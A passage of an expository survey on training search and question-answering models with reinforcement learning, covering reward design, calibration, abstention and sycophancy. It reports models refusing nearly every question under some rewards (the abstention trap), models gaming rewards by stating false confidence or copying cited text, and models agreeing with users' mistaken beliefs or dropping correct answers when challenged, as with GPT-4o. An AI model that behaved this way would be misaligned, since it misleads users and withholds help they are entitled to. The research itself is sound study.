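Other methods also help more when a question has several steps. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the paper's method scored 6.5 points higher than with ordinary GRPO on multi-step questions and 3.8 points higher on single-step ones. The method beat its best competitor on multi-step questions by only 0.7 points.

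Rewarding individual steps requires a way to judge which steps are good. Huang and colleagues could do this because they had built 14,000 training questions from a database and knew every intermediate answer and supporting passage. Users' questions don't come with that information, and there may be several good ways to reach the answer. Part of the appeal of rewarding only the final answer is that the model is free to find its own way.

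Two other systems try to judge steps on the open web. *STAMP* (2026) starts from the finished answer and checks which of the cited documents support the evidence needed. It then credits the action that first found each of those documents.

*FALCA* (Dou, Luo et al., 2026) addresses long searches, in which a model may settle on a wrong candidate answer early and then look only for evidence that supports it. The method adds a second agent that searches for evidence against each candidate. In training, the model receives rewards for the final answer and for reaching intermediate goals, and an AI judge also rates every turn as harmful, neutral, useful or critical. These ratings allow a good search to earn credit even when the final answer is wrong. They also bring back the risk that the model will learn to get high ratings without searching well, and rating every turn gives the judge many more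 chances to make mistakes.

### What a short answer leaves out

Training on verifiable rewards favours questions with short answers that a program can match, and test designers favour them too. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes BrowseComp, a well-known test of web research, as 1,266 questions that are hard to solve but have short answers that are easy to check. Such questions are a good test of whether a model can find an obscure fact, but not of whether it can explain why bread goes stale, because no single phrase is the correct answer to that.

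Search-R1 prompts the model to give its final answer "without detailed illustrations" and bases the reward only on that answer. A correct answer earns the full reward even if the reasoning behind it is false. The model earns no extra reward for citing a source, expressing doubt or pointing out that the question is ambiguous.

Ambiguity can also make the check unfair. One question in the tests by Liu and colleagues asks who wrote the screenplay for *Abandoned*. The reference answer is Elizabeth Sarnoff, who worked on a television series. The model found the 2010 Bosnian film *The Abandoned* and correctly named its writer, Zlatko Topčić, but the program marked the answer wrong. A person would probably have accepted a reply that identified the work.

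Skill at finding short answers also doesn't seem to carry over well to writing long ones. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested search models on four sets of long-answer questions about science, health and general research.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7B | 14.9 |
| Qwen3 8B with search tools, no further training | 31.9 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30B | 50.0 |
| DR Tulu 8B, after imitation | 53.9 |
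| DR Tulu 8B, after reinforcement learning | 65.6 |

Search-R1 scored less than half as much as a similar-sized model with no search training. Part of the gap may come from Search-R1's older base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on short answers. But none of the earlier open research models in the study gave citations, even when asked for a full report, and they scored zero on the citation part of the science test.

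Shao and colleagues first trained DR Tulu to imitate about 16,000 search sessions by GPT-5, some of them on short-answer questions. For reinforcement learning they used only questions that need long answers, scored with rubrics that were based on search results and updated during training. They also rewarded citations that supported the claims. A model can exploit that reward by copying retrieved passages word for word, because the copied text matches its citations perfectly even though it explains nothing. The updated rubrics can therefore include criteria that penalise copying.

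## Confidence, guessing and declining to answer

A search model looking for Jane Siberry's birthplace earned the same reward when it guessed "Toronto" as when it found the answer. A user who receives the guess can't tell that it is one. The model could help by stating how confident it is, if that confidence is accurate, or by declining to answer when it doesn't know. Common training methods tend to make models worse at both.

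### How training changes confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from the probability it assigns to an answer, from how often repeated samples agree in meaning, or from the number it gives when asked how confident it is.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict text and then fine-tuned it with RLHF, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

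Next-word training favours calibration. If a base model gives 90% probability to continuations that appear only 70% of the time, lowering that probability will reduce its loss. Reinforcement learning lacks this correction. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% probability and another 40%, and the first is right in 60% of such cases. If the reward model scores the first answer one point higher, the ideal policy at β = 0.5 gives it 92%, though it is still right only 60% of the time. Rewarding correct answers can have the same effect, because a model that always gives its favoured answer is right more often than one that sometimes gives the other.

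*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, measuring their confidence in the meanings of their answers. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned version were fairly well calibrated, but the version that also had DPO was significantly miscalibrated. Size mattered little for base models, and even those with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. The Mistral models and GPT-4 all date from 2023, so these comparisons are better evidence of what the training does than of how well calibrated today's systems are.

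### Reward models prefer stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Models with only supervised fine-tuning used a wide range of ratings, but after PPO or DPO the ratings clustered near the top of the scale.

To find out why, the team added confidence ratings to the pairs of answers in the first RewardBench. They compared two copies of the same answer, one with a random rating from 7 to 10 and the other with a rating from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the confident copy, even when the answer was the worse one in its pair. When the better answer had a low rating and the worse answer a high one, they chose the worse answer much more often than they did without ratings. A policy trained on such scores can therefore gain reward by expressing high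 confidence.

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections, neither of which needs new human labels. The first retrains the reward model on answers with random ratings attached, using the loss

L = −log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

This teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that graders chose and low confidence on answers they rejected.

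The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during PPO. The training program removes the stated confidence from an answer, scores what remains, and calculates

reward = q + 2(q − m)(s − 0.5)

where q is that score, m is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. An answer that scores 2 earns 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. For an answer that scores 0, the same two statements earn −0.8 and 0.8.

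Both corrections reduced calibration error in tests on six datasets with Llama and Mistral models, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, the first correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 6.4 points compared with ordinary PPO, and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. But both corrections tie confidence to the reward model's scores. If graders rate a fluent but false explanation highly, the first correction will teach the model to be confident about it.

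### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could use to infer them. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They prove that if 20% of the birthdays in a base model's training data appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result applies to calibrated base models, and later training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead.

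Kalai and colleagues argue that this seldom happens because most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it declines to answer those 40, it scores 60 and makes no errors. If it guesses, it averages 64 points and 36 errors, yet ranks higher. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of scoring. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit for "I don't know".

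A penalty for wrong answers can make "I don't know" the better response. If a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − k(1 − p) when it answers. "I don't know" scores 0, so answering has the higher expected score only when p is above k/(1 + k).

| Points for right / abstaining / wrong | Expected score at 30% confidence | At 60% | At 80% | Answering pays |
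|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Always |
| 1 / 0 / −1 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Above 50% |
| 1 / 0 / −3 | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 | Above 75% |

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such penalties and to state the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. For a threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t). (Their text gives 2 as the penalty for a 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) If the threshold is stated, a single model can do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is high enough. Otherwise, whether a bold or a cautious model scores best would depend on the penalty.

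The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* says the idea isn't new. Kalai and colleagues agree that others had noticed the problem with right-or-wrong grading, and point out that the SAT, an American university entrance test, used to deduct marks for wrong answers. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) credit a 2019 paper with proposing a three-way reward for question answering.

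The argument also explains less than its title suggests. It shows that guessing raises benchmark scores, but benchmarks affect a model only through what developers choose to train and release. Changing them would not stop human graders and reward models from favoring confident answers. It also wouldn't give a model accurate estimates of whether its answers are correct, which it needs to use any confidence threshold well.

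### Giving "I don't know" its own reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the three-way score as a reward in GRPO. One version of each model received +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. The other received +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining. The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B over four sets of factual questions. Its abstention rates were calculated by subtracting the percentages of correct and wrong answers from 100%.

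| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory: none | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| From memory: right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| From memory: three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| With retrieved documents: none | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With retrieved documents: right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With retrieved documents: three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

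The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention, as expected from the guessing argument. The three-way reward cut errors by more than half, but with retrieved documents, accuracy was nearly 8 points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward. The accuracy gap was larger on the linked questions in MuSiQue. Given documents, the model trained with the three-way reward answered 15.0% of these questions correctly and 15.9% wrongly, and declined the other 69%. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered 26.1% correctly and 73.7% wrongly.

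*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward called binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. A program retrieves web pages related to the question, and a language model checks whether they contradict the answer. The reward is 0 if the model finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a correct answer.

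A model could maximize this reward by abstaining every time, but the KL penalty discourages that. In the ideal-policy formula, correct answers and abstentions to a question have the same reward, so their probabilities rise by the same factor and only wrong answers become less likely. If the original model was ten times as likely to answer correctly as to abstain, the ideal policy keeps that ratio.

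The team trained Qwen3 8B on real prompts from chatbot users and tested it on PopQA's factual questions and GPQA's science questions, instructing it to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The rates of correct answers below and the abstention rates before training are calculated from other figures in the paper.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% | 22.3% |
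| PopQA after | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% | 40.2% |
| GPQA before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 49.4% |
| GPQA after | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% | 60.9% |

After training, the model gave about one-eighth fewer correct answers on PopQA and over 60% fewer wrong ones. When the team required it to make a best guess, its accuracy was slightly higher than before training (20.6% against 20.2%), so it hadn't forgotten the answers. Even after declining more than half the questions, it was still wrong on about 60% of those it answered.

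### How much reward abstaining should earn

Jha and colleagues kept +1 for correct answers and −1 for errors but varied the reward for abstaining. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. If the reward for abstaining is r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when confidence is above (1 + r)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | 2B model abstained | 4B model abstained |
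|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Before training, the 2-billion-parameter model was right 46.8% of the time when it had to choose an answer, and the 4-billion-parameter model was right 67.5% of the time. If a model can't separate the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, its confidence is the same on all of them, and its best policy is to answer all or none, depending on the threshold. The smaller model came close to this, abstaining on most questions once the threshold passed its overall accuracy. The larger one seems to have been more selective. At the highest reward, it still got 48.0% of questions right, and its errors fell to 10.3%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

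Abstention can also fail to develop. On open-ended mathematics problems, the 2B model originally abstained 0.03% of the time, and reinforcement learning left the rate at zero because there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. Fine-tuning the model first on examples that included "I don't know" solved this. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the best result with this method reduced errors from 34% to 26%, but it also reduced correct answers from 66% to 35%.

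### How training can collapse into constant abstention

Even with a sensible threshold, GRPO can train a model to abstain on every question, because it normalizes rewards across the attempts at each question. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question, and three are wrong while one abstains. The rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0, so the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each wrong answer an advantage of −0.58 and the abstention an advantage of +1.73.

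If the fourth attempt had been a correct answer instead of an abstention, the rewards would have been −1, −1, −1 and +1, and its advantage would also have been +1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a correct answer and an abstention the same advantage in such a group. Lowering the reward for abstaining to −0.9 wouldn't help, because the advantage would still be +1.73. The update makes the model more likely to abstain without teaching it anything about the question, and the model can start abstaining on questions it could have answered.

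Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. They found that, of the groups that affect how often a model abstains, those containing only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common early in training. With a batch size of 64, Llama 3.1 8B was soon abstaining 100% of the time. Every attempt then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

Their remedy makes the reward depend on whether any attempt in the group is correct. If at least one is, correct answers earn +1, and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is, abstentions earn +1 and errors −1. This alone doesn't remove the trap, since an abstention among three errors still has an advantage of +1.73. The team therefore trains in two stages. The first uses a right-or-wrong reward on a random half of the questions, so groups without a correct answer have no effect. The second uses the new reward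 on all questions.

Both parts of the first stage mattered. When the team used only the new reward throughout, the model abstained on 50% of test questions and got 36.0% right, a lower share than before training. When the first stage used only the right-or-wrong reward, abstentions disappeared, so the second stage had none to reinforce.

The table gives results on Natural Questions. The last column is the score per 100 questions, with +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each error.

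| Model and training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Llama, right-or-wrong | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| Llama, fixed three-way | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| Qwen, none | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen, right-or-wrong | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | −26.0 |
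| Qwen, fixed three-way | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

KARL keeps more correct answers than the fixed three-way reward, but it also makes more errors. Gao and colleagues rank it first using a reliability score that penalises heavy abstention. If correct answers and errors are weighted equally, KARL scores higher than the fixed reward for Llama but lower for Qwen. If an error subtracts three points, as it might for a medical question, the fixed reward scores higher for both models.

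Part of the reason is that KARL treats a single correct attempt as proof that the model can answer. If the model gets a question right only 10% of the time, 57% of groups of eight attempts will still contain at least one correct answer, and training will then discourage abstention. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the share of attempted answers that were correct. It keeps the three-way reward, but after GRPO calculates the advantages, it raises the advantage of abstaining on questions where most answers were wrong and lowers it where most were right. On 17 of 31 test datasets, this method was better than the fixed reward at deciding when to abstain, a modest improvement from a single training run.

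### Declining after a search

GopherCite could decline a question when its reward model gave every answer a low score, which required no change to the language model. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the search model to decide when to abstain. In one experiment, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and a fixed 0.05 for abstaining. Answering had a higher expected reward whenever the model's confidence was above 5%, but the trained model refused 99.9% of questions and got none right. Refusing is also much easier to learn than a search with several steps.

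Their method, AWA-RL, sets the reward separately for each question. They first measure how often an earlier version of the model, trained without any reward for abstaining, answers the question correctly. If that share is p, abstaining earns

1 − p^γ

where γ, between 0 and 1, is a "courage" setting. At γ = 1, abstaining on a question with a 30% success rate earns 0.70. At γ = 0.2, it earns only 0.21, so the model has more reason to keep searching. The training program also lowers the reward when the model abstains more often than expected across a batch, and raises it when the model abstains too seldom.

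The team tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three sets of linked questions. Before reinforcement learning, it had learned to search by imitating 5,000 examples from a stronger model.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

AWA-RL made about as many errors as the fixed reward, but its accuracy was 4 points higher. In the table, even the fixed reward no longer led to constant refusal, so imitation had already prevented the collapse. Without the imitation stage, AWA-RL at γ = 0.2 got 45.9% right and abstained on 24.6%. Developers still have to choose γ by trial and error, and they need known answers to measure p. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method could lead models to refuse more questions about minority cultures or less common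 languages, where models already tend to be weaker.

### Long answers, claim by claim

In a long answer, the model can usually include a claim, leave it out or say that it is unsure, without abstaining from the whole question. A good answer may do all three for different claims. Leaving a claim out is a little like saying "I don't know" to one small question, so the reward again determines how confident the model must be to include a claim.

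Suppose a model is writing a short biography. It is 95% sure of the person's profession, 80% sure of their birthplace and 40% sure of the year they won a prize. If its errors are independent, three possible rewards give these expected scores:

| Reward | Profession only | Profession and birthplace | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if every claim is right, otherwise 0 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Share of claims that are right | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
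| +1 for each right claim, −1 for each wrong one | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1.30 |

The first two rewards favour a one-line biography. The third favours including the two claims that are more likely right than wrong, but a model could also increase its reward by adding true statements that nobody asked for.

Binary RAR uses the first kind of reward for long answers too, but it only checks for contradictions, so a false claim passes if the retrieved pages don't mention the subject. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test. An AI judge splits the answer into claims, and the answer earns 1 only if reference documents support every claim. This catches more invented claims but penalises true ones that the documents omit. The method also deducts up to 0.2 for lack of detail, to discourage very short answers.

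The next table shows the average number of correct and wrong claims per answer. For the method by Wang and colleagues, these averages come from multiplying the number of claims by the share that were correct. The questions in LongFact require detailed answers on many subjects.

| Method, model and test | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Binary RAR, Qwen3 8B, biographies | 8.8 → 8.6 | 21.2 → 5.0 |
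| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 4B, biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 4B, LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, MiMo 7B, LongFact | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |

Most of the original claims in the biographies were false, and training removed them with little or no loss of correct ones. Part of the change for Qwen3 4B came from refusing about 30% of the questions outright. On LongFact, where the models were already right 85% to 90% of the time, training removed two or three correct claims for every wrong one. A reader who needs a full account might prefer the original answers.

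Attempts to restore the lost detail had mixed results. When Wang and colleagues rewarded answers for containing as many claims as the original model's, the answers grew longer but less accurate. When they instead rewarded answers that an AI judge rated more informative than the original model's, the number of claims hardly rose. Chen and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to preserve detail. When the penalty was too weak, their model gave brief, uninformative answers that contained few errors. At a suitable strength, answers were shorter than before training, but their AI-judged win rate on AlpacaEval was about the same, at 53.9% compared with 54.7% originally.

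Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B with VeriScore, which rewards the share of claims that the evidence supports, much like the scores used earlier to build factual preference pairs for DPO. This training reduced false claims almost as much as Binary RAR but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 42.2%, because the model learned to give vague, safe statements or irrelevant facts. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding the share of correct claims worked about as well as requiring every claim to be correct, so the advantage of an all-or-nothing reward may depend on how claims are checked. Training on an AI judge's general rating of quality raised the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%.

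A model trained to decline questions may also do so only when the prompt tells it to. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues included in half of the training prompts an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they left the instruction out of the test prompts, the model stopped declining such questions altogether. They recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question.

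## Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief

A model may know the right answer and still give a wrong one because the user seems to believe it. Researchers call this sycophancy, and two kinds of prompt bring it out in question answering. In the first, the user suggests a wrong answer along with the question. For example, a user might ask why bread goes stale faster in the fridge and add, "I think it's the dry air, but I'm really not sure", and a sycophantic model will blame dry air. In the second, the user replies to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and a sycophantic model abandons that answer.

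Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore measures "inappropriate agreement", where a model endorses something it should have corrected or qualified.

### Five assistants in 2023

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. On questions from TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, a tentative wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27%. Llama 2 showed the largest drop, and GPT-4 was the most robust.

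Asking "Are you sure?" also led the assistants to give up correct answers, even when they had said they were highly certain. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologised and named India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, they often repeated the error, even though they could name the real poet if asked.

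### What graders and reward models preferred

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the team looked for the cause in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, and a regression estimated how each feature affected the graders' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, but its effect was modest. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and the graders also favoured truthful answers.

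The team then wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and scored replies with the reward model used to train Claude 2. A persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The tests were deliberately severe, with each false answer chosen as the best of 4,096 attempts. The bare corrections also gave no details, so the 95% partly reflects a preference for fuller answers. Crowdworkers usually chose the explained corrections too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

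Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave biased praise and repeated users' misattributions more often. Best-of-n sampling with the same reward model made responses less likely to repeat misattributions or agree with users' suggested answers. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that earlier training contributed. But they point out that a reward model strongly penalising sycophancy should have trained it away.

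### How optimisation increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when optimisation makes agreement more common. The ideal policy formula gives each answer a weight of exp(reward/β). The change in any behaviour is the covariance between that behaviour and the weight, across the reference model's answers, divided by the average weight. If answers either agree with a false belief or correct it, the change in the share that agree is

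p(1 − p)(m_a − m_c) / [p · m_a + (1 − p) · m_c]

where p is the share of the reference model's answers that agree, and m_a and m_c are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. Agreement rises whenever m_a is larger than m_c.

For example, suppose 30% of the reference model's answers agree with the user's mistaken belief (p = 0.3), and their average weight is twice that of the rest. Agreement rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 1 / 1.3, or about 0.16, from 30% to 46%. If the model is confident in the correct answer, agreement changes little because p(1 − p) is tiny. If only 1% of its answers agree, the same double weight raises agreement to about 2%.

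That protection weakens when β, the coefficient of the KL penalty, is small. If all agreeing answers have one reward and all correcting answers have another, dividing β by ten raises the ratio between their weights to the tenth power.

| Agreement before training | Ratio of 2 | β halved (ratio of 4) | β divided by ten (ratio of 1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 63% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 91% |

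The value of p also depends on the whole prompt, including what the user has said. A model that always gives the starch explanation when asked neutrally might still give dry air as the cause 30% of the time once the user has suggested it. In that case, the model's ability to give the correct explanation does little to limit the effect of training.

A few very high scores can matter more than the average reward. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and 10% score 4. Agreeing answers average only 0.4, but at β = 1 their average weight, exp(reward/β), is 6.4, compared with 2.7 for corrections, so agreement rises. At β = 4 the average weights are 1.17 for agreeing answers and 1.28 for corrections, so agreement falls. The same reward model can therefore reduce sycophancy under a strong KL penalty and increase it under a weak one.

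### How graders' choices produce the extra reward

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction show which kind graders prefer. Shapira and colleagues measure graders' bias toward agreement as the average log-odds that they choose the agreeing answer in such pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the graders accurately, agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than corrections exactly when this bias is positive.

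Agreeing answers can win most of their comparisons with corrections and still earn less reward on average. Suppose ten equally common agreeing answers are each compared with the same correction. Graders prefer nine of them to the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth, an absurd one, only 1% of the time. In log-odds, the nine answers each add 0.41 to the total and the tenth subtracts 4.60. The average is slightly negative, so the correction earns more reward than the agreeing answers do on average.

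Graders might favour agreement because it seems kinder or more supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suggest that shared misconceptions should have a stronger effect when people grade answers to their own questions, but they didn't test this.

### Testing the prediction

The team tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief or an "Are you sure?" challenge to factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set. For each prompt, a model generated 64 answers when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct the user. Several public reward models then scored all 128. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This happened slightly more often with "Are you sure?" than with a suggested answer.

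The team then divided the prompts by whether the reward model favoured agreement and applied best-of-n, using a different model from the one that had produced the scored answers. As n grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward model favoured it and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its supervised fine-tuned version.

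The 30% to 40% figure comes from answers written to specification, which may differ from those a model would normally give. It also means the reward models favoured correcting the user on most prompts. Whether training makes a model more sycophantic overall therefore depends on which questions it covers and how large the differences in weight are.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is β log(m_a/m_c), or zero if corrections already have the higher average weight. In the 30% example at β = 1, the penalty is log 2, or 0.69, which halves the weight of every agreeing answer and keeps agreement at 30%. They prove that, of all policies that don't increase agreement, the resulting policy is the closest to ordinary RLHF in KL divergence. The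 penalty doesn't remove the agreement that was already there.

Calculating a separate penalty for every question would be impractical, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. They did not train a model with either version. Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman had already tested a similar idea, announced in CHAI's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). Their method detects agreement from a model's internal activations and subtracts a penalty for it from the reward, which reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

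Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the policy can learn to exploit the detector, for example by implying agreement through emphasis without stating it. Applying the penalty also requires knowing which users are wrong, because it would otherwise penalize a model for confirming a correct belief.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, days after updating GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI withdrew the update because it had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In a follow-up post, it said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

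OpenAI's automatic tests and its trials with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Its launch process had no specific test for sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues consider such accounts consistent with their mechanism. As in their untested conjecture, people in this case rated answers to their own questions, although OpenAI changed several things at once. User ratings can be a poor guide even when people rate honestly. Stanford (2026) reports that in a study of advice on personal conflicts, agreeable models left users less empathetic and more convinced that they were right, but users still preferred those models.

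### What other preference datasets contain

Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for the same bias in three sets of human judgements: Anthropic's data, in which crowdworkers played the part of users; votes from Chatbot Arena; and Community Alignment, which collected judgements from annotators in five countries. An AI judge rated how far each answer agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. The last two rows show, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less.

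| | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference when a factual claim was valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference when a moral or personal claim was invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. A reward model may still learn from these cases to favour agreement in general, including when the user is wrong. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured disagreement. The datasets differ in their questions, instructions and graders, so the comparison can't show which of these explains the contrasting results.

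### When sycophancy appears in training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. The three tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when challenged, how often it matched the user's opinions, and how far it protected the user's self-image when giving advice. The table gives the scores for the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after preference training.

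| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Matching opinions | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protecting self-image | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The models had already become far more flattering by the end of supervised fine-tuning. For OLMo 3, the largest rise in opinion matching, 11.7 points, came from the later stage that used verifiable rewards.

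Human preferences may still contribute to sycophancy, despite these results. Much of the fine-tuning data came from stronger models that had already had preference training, so the data could have reflected graders' preferences. Yang and colleagues also found that preferred answers in all three models' preference data activated an internal "sycophancy direction" more than rejected ones did. Where a score had already reached 92%, preference training could not raise it much further.

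In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain some of the disagreement by separating the two prompts. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Every base model already shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and usually gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to an unreliable stranger's. Further training largely kept this ranking and made the models hold their answers more firmly.

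The tendency to give in when asked "Are you sure?" appeared later in training. The base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers. The released models dropped more than half of their weakly held answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. In Tülu 3, the tendency was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage.

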